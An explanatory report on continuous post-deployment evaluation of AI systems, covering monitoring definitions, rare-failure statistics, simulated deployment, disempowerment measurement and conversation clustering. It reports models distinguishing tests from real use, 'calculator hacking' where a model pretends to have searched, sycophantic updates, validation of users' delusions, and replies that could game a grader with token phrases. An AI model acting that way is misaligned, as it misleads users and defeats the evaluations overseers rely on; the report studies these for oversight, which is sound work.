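# Continuous evaluation of AI systems after deployment: finding unforeseen impacts and keeping regulation up to date

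## What evaluation after launch is and what tests before launch miss

Continuous evaluation of an AI system means repeatedly measuring and judging the system and its effects while people are using it, and using the results in decisions about it. It complements the tests that developers run before release, in which they put a model through fixed sets of questions, ask specialists to attack it and count how often it produces something it should not. Developers learn a good deal about a model from those tests, but much less about what happens when millions of people use it for months in homes, schools and offices. Companies, regulators, academics and civil society groups all do some continuous evaluation, and European Union law requires part of it. Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-documented case, but the same questions arise for software that screens job applicants or helps doctors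 diagnose patients.

### Terms and scope

The terms used for evaluation after launch are not settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one set of definitions in March 2026 in NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The study counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", so a trial with a small share of users qualifies. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement after that point, including tracking, evaluation and data collection.

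That definition of monitoring is broad enough to include evaluation, but it helps to keep the two apart. Monitoring means collecting and tracking data, while evaluation adds a judgement about what the data mean. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between measurement, which assigns a number or category to something, and evaluation, which puts the result into context. For example, counting how many people ask a chatbot for medical advice is monitoring, and deciding whether the answers leave them better or worse off is evaluation.

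NIST AI 800-4 does not define impact or incident. Participants in its workshops asked "how to define impact?", and Rao and colleagues report from the literature that "AI incident" is a fairly new term without a clear meaning. A workable definition of an impact is a change for people or society that someone attributes to a system and judges to matter. This judgment is unavoidable because whether a loss of independence, for example, is a harm depends on one's view of what is good for people. An incident can then be defined as a single event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Incidents have a date and usually a victim, but an impact may have neither.

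Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 people from US federal agencies, one with 26 invited experts from universities, industry and civil society, and one with 157 attendees through NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although the study reports over 250 participants.) They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks into themes, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the remarks come from notes. These methods provide good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but weak evidence of how common or serious each difficulty is.

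The team arrived at six categories of monitoring:

| Category | Guiding question | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting a decline in performance, often with no reliable correct answers to compare against |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
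| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Too little research on feedback loops between people and AI |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Models that behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Rules that change over time and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

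Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have underexplored human factors.

To keep the work tractable, they also looked only at ways of measuring an AI system and the components immediately around it, and left out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. Even their sixth category covers properties of a system that have wide effects, rather than the effects themselves. The restriction is understandable, but it excludes some of the places where impacts would show. To find out whether a chatbot was making pupils worse at writing, for example, one would want to look at the pupils' writing.

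### Three kinds of information

A wider boundary appears in the work of Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They sort what one could learn about AI in use into three kinds of information:

- Model integration and usage: which application makers build on a model, in which industries and regions, and how heavily people use it. The companies that host models on their servers usually hold this.
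- Application usage: what people do with the finished product, as seen in system logs, user feedback and field tests. Application developers usually hold this.
- Impacts and incidents: adverse events, near-misses and wider effects on society. The sources here are incident reports, surveys of affected people, and indicators such as employment rates or income disparity.

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) describe the questions for evaluation after launch as who uses AI, how they use it and which harms it causes.

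Integration data, usage data and evidence about impacts are valuable mostly in combination. For example, integration data might show that many employers rely on the same few language models, and usage data that recruiters use them to screen CVs. Evidence about impacts might then show that applicants with certain names do worse. Each finding alone could seem minor or local, but together they point to the same fault across a whole labour market, so an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere.

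Information about an AI system's use and impacts is hard to combine because different organisations hold different parts of it. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it sees both how much people use the product and what they use it for. When the language-learning company Duolingo builds a product on an OpenAI model, each company has only part of this information, and customers expect confidentiality from their supplier. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and there may be no central record of its use. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking companies for specific figures, such as usage by industry code or by region, but concede that competitors could use these figures to find gaps in the market. Information about impacts seems the hardest to get, because no company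 in the supply chain collects it simply by running its service.

### One turn of the cycle

This information is useful only if somebody interprets it and acts on it. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework from the proceedings of a 2026 conference, sets out a full cycle in six stages: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. Its example, a hypothetical trial at a school that adopts a chatbot, shows how the stages connect.

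School leaders, teachers and families first state what worries them, in this case that people will rely too much on the chatbot. Evaluators turn this worry into a construct, which is something they cannot observe directly but can measure through indicators. Here the construct is that teachers and students might defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement. The evaluators then look for behaviour that would reveal this, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes. They run trials with teachers from different schools and with different levels of experience, and they deliberately recruit some people who do not use AI, since it can affect them too. After discussing the findings with the school, they set up monitoring.

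Suppose that after some months the records show teachers checking fewer quizzes. This is a signal, meaning a pattern that may point to an impact nobody has confirmed yet. Software can detect it, but interpreting it takes people who know the school. The teachers may have stopped exercising judgement, or they may have learned that the arithmetic quizzes are reliable and only the history ones need a second look. Pupils' results and conversations with staff would help to show which explanation is right. If teachers have stopped exercising judgement, the school can retrain staff, change the tool or require a teacher's approval before a quiz goes out. The next round of tests should also change. For example, evaluators might plant quizzes that omit a required topic and count how many teachers notice.

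Schwartz and colleagues summarise the recurring part of this as "observe, interpret, diagnose, act", with the findings used to revise constructs, scenarios and metrics. They acknowledge that the work is slower and more expensive than automated testing, that it needs research protocols to protect participants, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. They also want monitoring to stop short of continuous surveillance of individuals, which means collecting less data than is technically possible and accepting some blind spots.

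### Rare failures

Given that expense, it would be much better to find the problems before launch. Part of the reason why developers cannot is arithmetic.

If a developer runs n independent test conversations and the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. So 10,000 tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day (a round figure for illustration) would fail about 30,000 times a day.

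A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 test conversations (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000). If the system handles 100 million conversations a day after launch, the same failure will occur about 1,000 times a day.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Failures a day at 100 million conversations |
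|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 30 million | 10 |

The last column is volume multiplied by failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the same formula but describes it as only a first approximation that assumes independent events under fixed conditions. Real failures cluster, since a trick for getting round a safeguard can spread among users within hours and a faulty update can spoil thousands of conversations at once. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Counting only harmful replies will give a lower number than counting gibberish as well.

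A small test can help forecast failures that are too rare for it to catch directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt will get a dangerous answer, instead of recording a single pass or fail, because a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the five-hundredth try. They then use the ten riskiest prompts to fit a line to how the risk (on a transformed scale) grows with the number of prompts, and extend the line to the much larger number expected in use. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts from only 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

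That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a system. The forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test, and they assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also had to say in advance which behaviour they were looking for, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical, so their method can estimate how often a known kind of failure will happen but offers little help with kinds nobody has thought of.

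### Changed contexts

The assumption that test prompts match real use often fails. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note that developers mostly test on handwritten, synthetic or deliberately difficult prompts, which are too narrow and unusual to represent ordinary use. Models can also distinguish tests from real use. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, in which case the test doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use.

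To address this, they take de-identified conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, have the new model write the next reply, and grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, this method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the subset of cases where the two methods could be compared, it was correct 92% of the time, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

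Tests before launch can therefore improve a lot, but they still miss things. For GPT-5.4, the rehearsal did no better overall than a forecast that every rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. It badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the rehearsal set-up and the live service, which engineers can probably reduce. Engineers can do less about the age of the conversations used in the rehearsal, because new tools, world events and even the seasons change what people ask for. Rehearsals are also likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations again has only about a 10% chance of appearing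 in a rehearsal of 1 million, by the formula above.

Context also includes the tools and other AI systems a system is connected to, and the work it is used for. Stein and Dunlop point out that a system may perform differently once someone connects it to a web browser or another tool, and that nobody can foresee every consequence of two AI systems interacting. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, a University of Michigan white paper by Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), distinguishes between an AI output that is one piece of evidence among many and one that serves as a draft decision for a person to confirm. The same model could be equally accurate in both cases, but its mistakes are much more likely to go uncorrected in an office where people tend to sign what is put in front of them. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues would therefore evaluate a diagnostic tool by patient outcomes,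 such as hospital readmission, as well as by whether the diagnosis was right.

One method Jabbour and colleagues recommend is the shadowing study, in which professionals see the AI's output during real work but do not act on it. This is a safe way to find errors in a realistic setting, but it cannot show what people do once they are free to rely on the system.

### People and institutions that adapt

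In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues separate first-order effects (a system's immediate outputs) from second-order effects (the longer-term consequences of using it) and third-order effects (the broader changes that follow from AI's role in society). Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, measure first-order effects. Most benchmarks for generative AI consist of independent pairs of one question and one answer, so they include no user who could learn, come to trust the system, get bored or change a habit. They leave out how people interpret AI output and act on it, which Schwartz and colleagues consider arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking.

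Even a perfect test of individual outputs would miss over-reliance, which can develop without any output being faulty. A single good answer from a chatbot does a student no harm, and a grader would rightly pass it. After fifty good answers, the student may have stopped attempting the problems. The teacher may have responded by dropping homework from the final mark, which changes how the school assesses pupils. Flattery can build up in a similar way, and OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 only after the public had begun to use it.

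Simulation could cover this as well only if simulated users can stand in for people whose habits shift over a school year. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns of conversation instead of one, and in preliminary experiments their estimates did not improve meaningfully. But those experiments counted misbehaviour by the model. They did not test whether simulated users can represent changes in people's habits, which is a different and much harder question.

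*Reality Check* proposes field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several sessions, spread across days or weeks. The conditions are partly controlled, with random assignment, and researchers record both what the system produces and what the participants do next. Developers could run such tests before launch, and the tests would plausibly catch a fair number of problems that benchmarks miss. But this is a position paper, and it reports no field test that would show whether they do. Schwartz and colleagues also accept that feedback from thousands of people does not necessarily show how a system affects democracy or the labour market. A few weeks may be long enough for one person to form a habit, but not for a hospital to reorganise its staffing around a new tool. If a developer waited for that, competitors would have long since overtaken the model being tested.

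### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar, gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still control it but cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Even a careful early search can miss these consequences because, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, young technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life.

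Monitoring addresses the first half of Collingridge's dilemma by helping people learn of a technology's effects sooner. Genus and Stirling complain that readers often reduce Collingridge's advice to constantly searching for errors and preferring technologies that can still be corrected when an error is found. His other strategies included keeping alternatives available and managing entrenchment, the process by which other things come to depend on one technology.

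The second half of the dilemma applies unevenly to AI. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace a bad version within days, which is far easier than rebuilding a road network or recalling a car. But one participant in the NIST workshops described open-weight models, whose weights are published, as "impossible to retract". In either case, users keep the habits they formed around the model. A school that has rewritten its courses around a chatbot cannot go back to the old ones the day the provider changes the model.

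## Why some impacts are matters of judgement and spread thinly over many people

A school that comes to depend on a chatbot might not notice a problem, for two reasons. Its teachers may disagree about whether the dependence is bad, because some may see lost judgement and others saved time. Or the change in each pupil may be too small to see, even if the total change across a country is large.

An impact is evaluative when people can recognise it only by applying a value judgement, as with unfair treatment or a loss of autonomy. It is diffuse when it falls so thinly on so many people that it may be invisible in any single case. Either property can occur without the other:

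| | Visible in single cases | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | A self-driving car crashes | Low levels of lead affect many children's thinking and behaviour |
| **Evaluative** | An algorithm helps officials single out families unfairly | A video site steers people who doubt an election towards claims of fraud |

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses all of these examples except lead. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. The victims and their losses were identifiable, but calling the algorithm discriminatory requires a judgement about which differences in treatment are unfair. YouTube, the video site, allegedly recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to the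 users who most doubted the result. It is unclear whether this harmed any individual user, and it harmed society only if one considers polarised political debate a harm in itself.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of lead. Regulators once permitted levels of exposure that turned out to have cognitive and behavioural effects on children. People with different values would agree that these effects are bad, but no parent could have detected them by looking at one child. Similarly, a medical chatbot might lead one user in 50,000 to see a doctor too late. Even if the delay led to something as clearly harmful as a missed cancer, no single doctor would see enough of these patients to suspect the chatbot.

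### Impacts as stand-ins for harm

Metcalf and colleagues compared proposals for assessing algorithms with older kinds of impact assessment, in which somebody estimates a project's effects and, ideally, submits the estimate to a body that can demand changes. They call what people suffer a "harm" and use "impact" only for what an assessment records. Impacts, in this sense, are constructs that people build to evaluate harms, and they only stand in for those harms.

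Harm depends on circumstances, so the same wrong decision may ruin one family and merely annoy another. An organisation that has to record and compare harms across thousands of cases, however, needs categories that mean the same thing in every case and that engineers, lawyers and regulators can all use. These groups have to agree on the categories, and the result depends on who takes part and how much power they have. The organisation then manages the categories and can easily overlook any harm that falls outside them.

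Environmental assessment is a fairly benign example of the gap between what assessors measure and what people care about. Assessors estimate how much more polluted a river would be if a project went ahead than if it did not. People living nearby care about illness, inedible crops and whether they can still enjoy the river, none of which the assessment measures directly. Connecting pollution to these effects requires a chemist to trace the toxin through the groundwater, a clinician to explain what it does to the body, and perhaps a psychologist to assess how exposure affects children's learning.

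The gap was much wider in a 2018 report on Facebook's role in Myanmar, which Facebook commissioned from the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility. The firm used the categories of international human rights law. Under the right to security, it recorded that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report never mentioned the refugee crisis that prompted it, in which 650,000 Rohingya had to flee to Bangladesh.

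Their other main case is a scoring system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which helps child-protection staff decide which reports of abuse to investigate. Officials wanted to find children at risk of severe harm. The system instead predicts whether someone will refer the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care, both of which appear in official records. Metcalf and colleagues draw on the writer Virginia Eubanks, who objects that these are actions by agencies and communities, and only proxies for what a child suffers. The records miss abuse that nobody reports, and a family that neighbours keep reporting may look dangerous even if it is not.

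These cases were hand-picked, so they show that proxies can measure the harm poorly, but not how often this happens. A poor proxy can also do some good. After the Myanmar report and considerable public pressure, Facebook removed accounts linked to the country's military, including its commander-in-chief's.

With algorithms, the particular danger is that technology companies will rely on the many metrics they already have, such as error rates and the differences in error rates between groups. Metcalf and colleagues warn that such metrics may suit an organisation well and still be far from what people experience. A company that assesses itself can even come to define what counts as an adequate assessment. Honest assessors also struggle to know whether they have covered all the harms, because the only way to check is to look for ones they missed, and that takes another assessment. Metcalf and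 colleagues call this the assessor's regress, and they think it ends only when people with different kinds of expertise, including those affected, agree that the list of harms is good enough.

### Deaths and other plain harms

People can recognise some harms without first agreeing on a construct. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, nobody has to debate whether the death is bad.

The death is a real harm, and Metcalf and colleagues do not deny this, since they insist that something "constructed" can still be real. But to count the death as an impact of an AI system, somebody must claim that it would not have happened without the system, and Paeth and colleagues point out that such a claim may be impossible to settle.

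Suppose a man dies of a heart attack after a chatbot tells him that his chest pain is probably indigestion. An evaluator would need to know whether he would otherwise have called an ambulance. To judge the chatbot overall, the evaluator would also have to decide whether to offset such deaths against the people who went to hospital because of its advice, and whether to compare it with a doctor, a search engine or no advice at all. These choices could determine whether the chatbot appears to cause more deaths than it prevents.

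So even deaths need some construction as an impact, because they have to be attributed and compared, but almost everyone agrees on the value judgement. For a loss of autonomy, the value judgement is also open to dispute. Metcalf and colleagues' argument therefore seems much more important for evaluative impacts than for plain ones.

Deciding how much harm is too much also requires judgement. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time. That rate might be acceptable in a general-purpose assistant, but it could be reason enough not to release a chatbot for mental health support. Since the rate is the same in both cases, measuring it more accurately would not settle whether it is acceptable.

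### Measuring a loss of autonomy

Evaluators can still quantify an impact that is a matter of judgement if they define what they are counting. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?* for disempowerment in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

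Anthropic's summary of the study uses the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them false ideas about which other roles would suit them. It might lead them to put job titles or pay above the creative work they care about more. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out what motivates them, which they then send unchanged.

This definition already implies answers to some contested questions. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment, so someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. By the same rule, pupils who could no longer write an essay unaided might not count as disempowered unless they needed that skill to understand the world or to act on their values, though many teachers would disagree.

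A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to disempowerment. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe", following written instructions. On the scale for beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe.

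Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 of them. The rates also vary by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

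Signs that disempowerment had actually happened were rarer, at 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. For example, some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. They think these figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets something may never return to say so, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them.

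All these rates are best treated as rough. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on the three scales in the table and on four others for conditions, such as emotional attachment, that may make disempowerment more likely. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of the 350 labels exactly and came within one level on 96%. But there are only four levels, so a severe case rated as moderate still counts as a success in the 96% figure.

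False alarms are a bigger worry. The severe rate for beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screening. If Claude wrongly rated 1% of the harmless conversations in that group as severe, false alarms could account for nearly all of the 1,140. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. They are probably not all false alarms, because Sharma and colleagues describe quite specific patterns, such as Claude replying "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that they were under surveillance. But they also say that the study does not give high-precision estimates.

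Agreement with a human labeller also shows only that the model applies the instructions roughly as a person would. It does not show that the scale is valid, that is, that it actually measures loss of autonomy. The study covered single conversations with one company's product in one week, and the researchers could not ask users what they valued. As Sharma and colleagues say, interviews and repeated observation of the same people would help.

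Small changes of wording can affect validity as well. The study used an Anthropic tool in which a model answers a question about every conversation, so that no researcher has to read private chats. Anthropic (2026) later let three outside research groups design their own studies with this tool. It found that a poorly phrased question can lead to categories that misrepresent the conversations. The groups had tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

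A measure like this is perhaps most useful for comparisons over time, but these are difficult too. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may really have become more dependent. They may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or have rated fewer conversations for ordinary mistakes because Claude made fewer of them. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

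Evaluators can instead measure something narrower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of 1 million conversations sought personal guidance, and measured how often Claude responded with excessive validation or praise. Such flattery is easier to spot in a transcript than lost autonomy, but it is a less direct measure of the harm.

Another response is to do without a single number. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) proposes an audit of whether an AI project serves sustainability and the public interest. Auditors interview the people behind the project and rate their answers against published criteria. The aim is to lay out the reasons so that others can argue with them, not to verify that the project is in the public interest. Such an audit could hardly cover a million conversations, but it makes the value judgements much easier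 to see than a classifier does.

### Harm that produces no incident

Incident databases are the most familiar way to record what goes wrong with AI, and they suit concentrated harms best. The AI Incident Database, which Paeth and colleagues help to run, held more than 750 incidents when they reviewed it in 2024. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm "event" and rely mostly on news reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures.

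Paeth and colleagues ask what such a database should do with a harm that emerges across thousands of people and is "potentially unobservable at the individual level". Their editors accept these cases and try to take a broader view of them, but find them perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare. A broader definition would not help much, because somebody has to notice a harm before they can report it. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD's incident monitor already covers any "series of events" in which AI leads to harm, even indirectly, but it also works from public reports. The framework treats the counts in both databases as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because people underreport, but for a harm that no individual can detect, that lower bound may well be zero.

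Individuals cannot detect an effect this small. Suppose that, without an update, 10.0% of a chatbot's 100 million users would go a whole month without discussing an important decision with another person, and that after the update the figure is 10.2%. There are now 10.2 million people in this position, 200,000 more than there would have been. If the update pushed nobody in the other direction, the chance that it made the difference for any one of them is 200,000 divided by 10.2 million, or about 2%. None of them could honestly report that the chatbot had isolated them, and a journalist who interviewed fifty of them would expect the update to have made the difference for about one, but could not tell which.

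Harm that builds up within one person's life, like the student's over-reliance on good answers, produces no incident either. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give the example of an assistant that keeps confirming a user's suspicion that other people cannot be trusted. They offer this as an illustration, with no evidence that it is common. They note that if a user becomes more isolated, using the assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both.

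### How many people a comparison needs

If single cases cannot reveal the rise from 10.0% to 10.2%, one has to compare groups. Imagine that some users have the updated chatbot, others have the old version, and the groups are otherwise alike. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the "power" of the test) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. *Statistical primer*, a 2018 guide to sample sizes, gives an approximate formula for the number of people needed in each group:

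n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. The number 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.100 and p₂ = 0.102, both square roots are about 0.426, so the top of the fraction is about 1.426. The bottom is 0.002², or 0.000004, so each group needs about 356,000 people.

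The small denominator causes the trouble. Halving the difference makes the required sample about four times as large:

| Rise from 10.0% to | Extra people among 100 million users | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0% | 2 million | 3,800 |
| 11.0% | 1 million | 14,800 |
| 10.2% | 200,000 | 356,000 |
| 10.1% | 100,000 | 1.4 million |

A survey of 1,000 people per group would have about a 5% chance of finding a significant difference between 10.0% and 10.2%, hardly more than if there were no difference. A university team could rarely afford to recruit the 712,000 people needed to detect it reliably. That many people would be less than 1% of the chatbot's users, and the provider might already have their records. The company responsible for a diffuse impact is therefore often the only one able to detect it.

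Even the provider needs an accurate measure of the behaviour. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the people who show the behaviour and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. The flagged share would then rise from 12.5% to 12.65%, and the provider would need about 767,000 people per group instead of 356,000, which it could still manage. But if users also started to phrase things differently, and the share wrongly flagged rose from 5.0% to 5.2%, the flagged share would rise by 0.18 percentage points without any change in behaviour. That is more than the 0.15 points from the real effect. A larger sample would not remove this error, but it would make people more confident in the wrong result.

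Sometimes an impact looks diffuse only because it is averaged over people who are affected differently. A rise of 0.2 percentage points across all users could come from a rise of 4 points, from 10% to 14%, among 5% of them. If evaluators knew which 5%, they would need only about 1,000 people per group to detect the rise. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use went with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little or no change for the rest, so little could be learned about any of them from the average. They add that looking at subgroups can mislead too. Someone who tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed, so it is best to choose the groups in advance or confirm the finding on new data.

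### When a measure becomes a target

These difficulties may tempt evaluators to measure whatever is easiest. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) sorted existing measures for AI ethics by the harms they relate to. It linked 198 of them to allocative harm, where a system distributes resources or opportunities to the disadvantage of some groups, and 104 to representational harm, where a system reinforces the subordination of a social group. Most of the measures for representational harm were mathematical or statistical, such as how prominently people from different groups appear in images. Software can measure this prominence, which is useful to know, but the result does not show whether anyone feels demeaned or comes to think less of a group.

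The law also affects what is easy to measure. Metcalf and colleagues observe that work on algorithmic fairness in the United States has concentrated on disparities between the groups that employment discrimination law protects, partly because companies want to limit their liability. Such measures are useful, but Li and colleagues say it is a mistake to treat what is easily counted as a complete account of safety. Doing so would leave out NIST's category of large-scale impacts, which has no settled measures.

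According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Metcalf and colleagues apply this to impact assessment, arguing that an organisation that works only on its metrics will fail to minimise the harm those metrics are meant to measure.

This could happen with user ratings of chatbots. Ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and developers have long used human feedback to build preference models, which predict what people will like and are used to train chatbots. But Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.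 A company that maximised approval could therefore make its product more disempowering while its main indicator of quality improved.

Whether this happens in practice is less clear. Sharma and colleagues tested it with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used a standard Anthropic preference model to select among them. Selecting from more replies did not substantially change how often the selected reply was disempowering. So, at least on these prompts, the preference model did not push Claude towards disempowering replies, but it did little to prevent them either.

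Replacing approval with a measure of disempowerment would not solve the problem. The model that graded the replies in this experiment sometimes judged identical advice differently only because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best". A chatbot trained to score well with that grader could learn to add the phrase while still making people's decisions for them. Developers would be more likely to notice this if they kept some measures out of training, such as asking users a few weeks later whether they still stood by what they had done.

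## Finding unforeseen patterns in usage records and public posts

Sharma and colleagues decided what disempowerment was and how to rate it before they measured it, so their scale would have missed any other worrying behaviour in the same conversations. To find patterns nobody has thought of, companies and researchers instead use software to sort a large body of text by subject, then look at which subjects appear and which are growing. The text can come from a company's records of conversations or from public posts.

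### Sorting text without a list of topics

The first step is to use an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For example, "I can't sleep before exams" and "How do I calm down the night before a test?" have similar vectors even though they share few words.

An algorithm then groups the vectors. A common one, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Analysts don't specify the topics in advance. A language model then labels each group from a sample of its texts, for example as "exam anxiety", and analysts count how many texts fall into the group each week.

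The search needs no list of topics, but it can still miss one because people choose how many groups to create and what the software compares. If they ask for too few groups, exam anxiety may be hidden in a general group about studying. If the software compares conversations by task, it will group a request for a poem about a dead parent with other requests for poems, whereas comparing them by the user's mood would group it with other conversations about grief.

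### Clio and what followed it

Anthropic built an early system of this kind, Clio, for its chatbot Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as the task, the language or the number of turns. Clio then uses k-means to cluster short summaries of the conversations, has a model write a title and description for each cluster, and arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy. Analysts browse the result as a map and can colour it, for example by how often Claude refused a request. They never see the conversations. The team estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

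To check the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio estimates the proportions of common topics accurately. But conversations that a model writes from a list of categories are probably tidier than real ones, and the test does not show whether Clio would detect a small, odd topic.

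Clio has been most clearly useful against organised abuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a spam network, which the company banned. Clio also exposed faults in Anthropic's automatic filters, which had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

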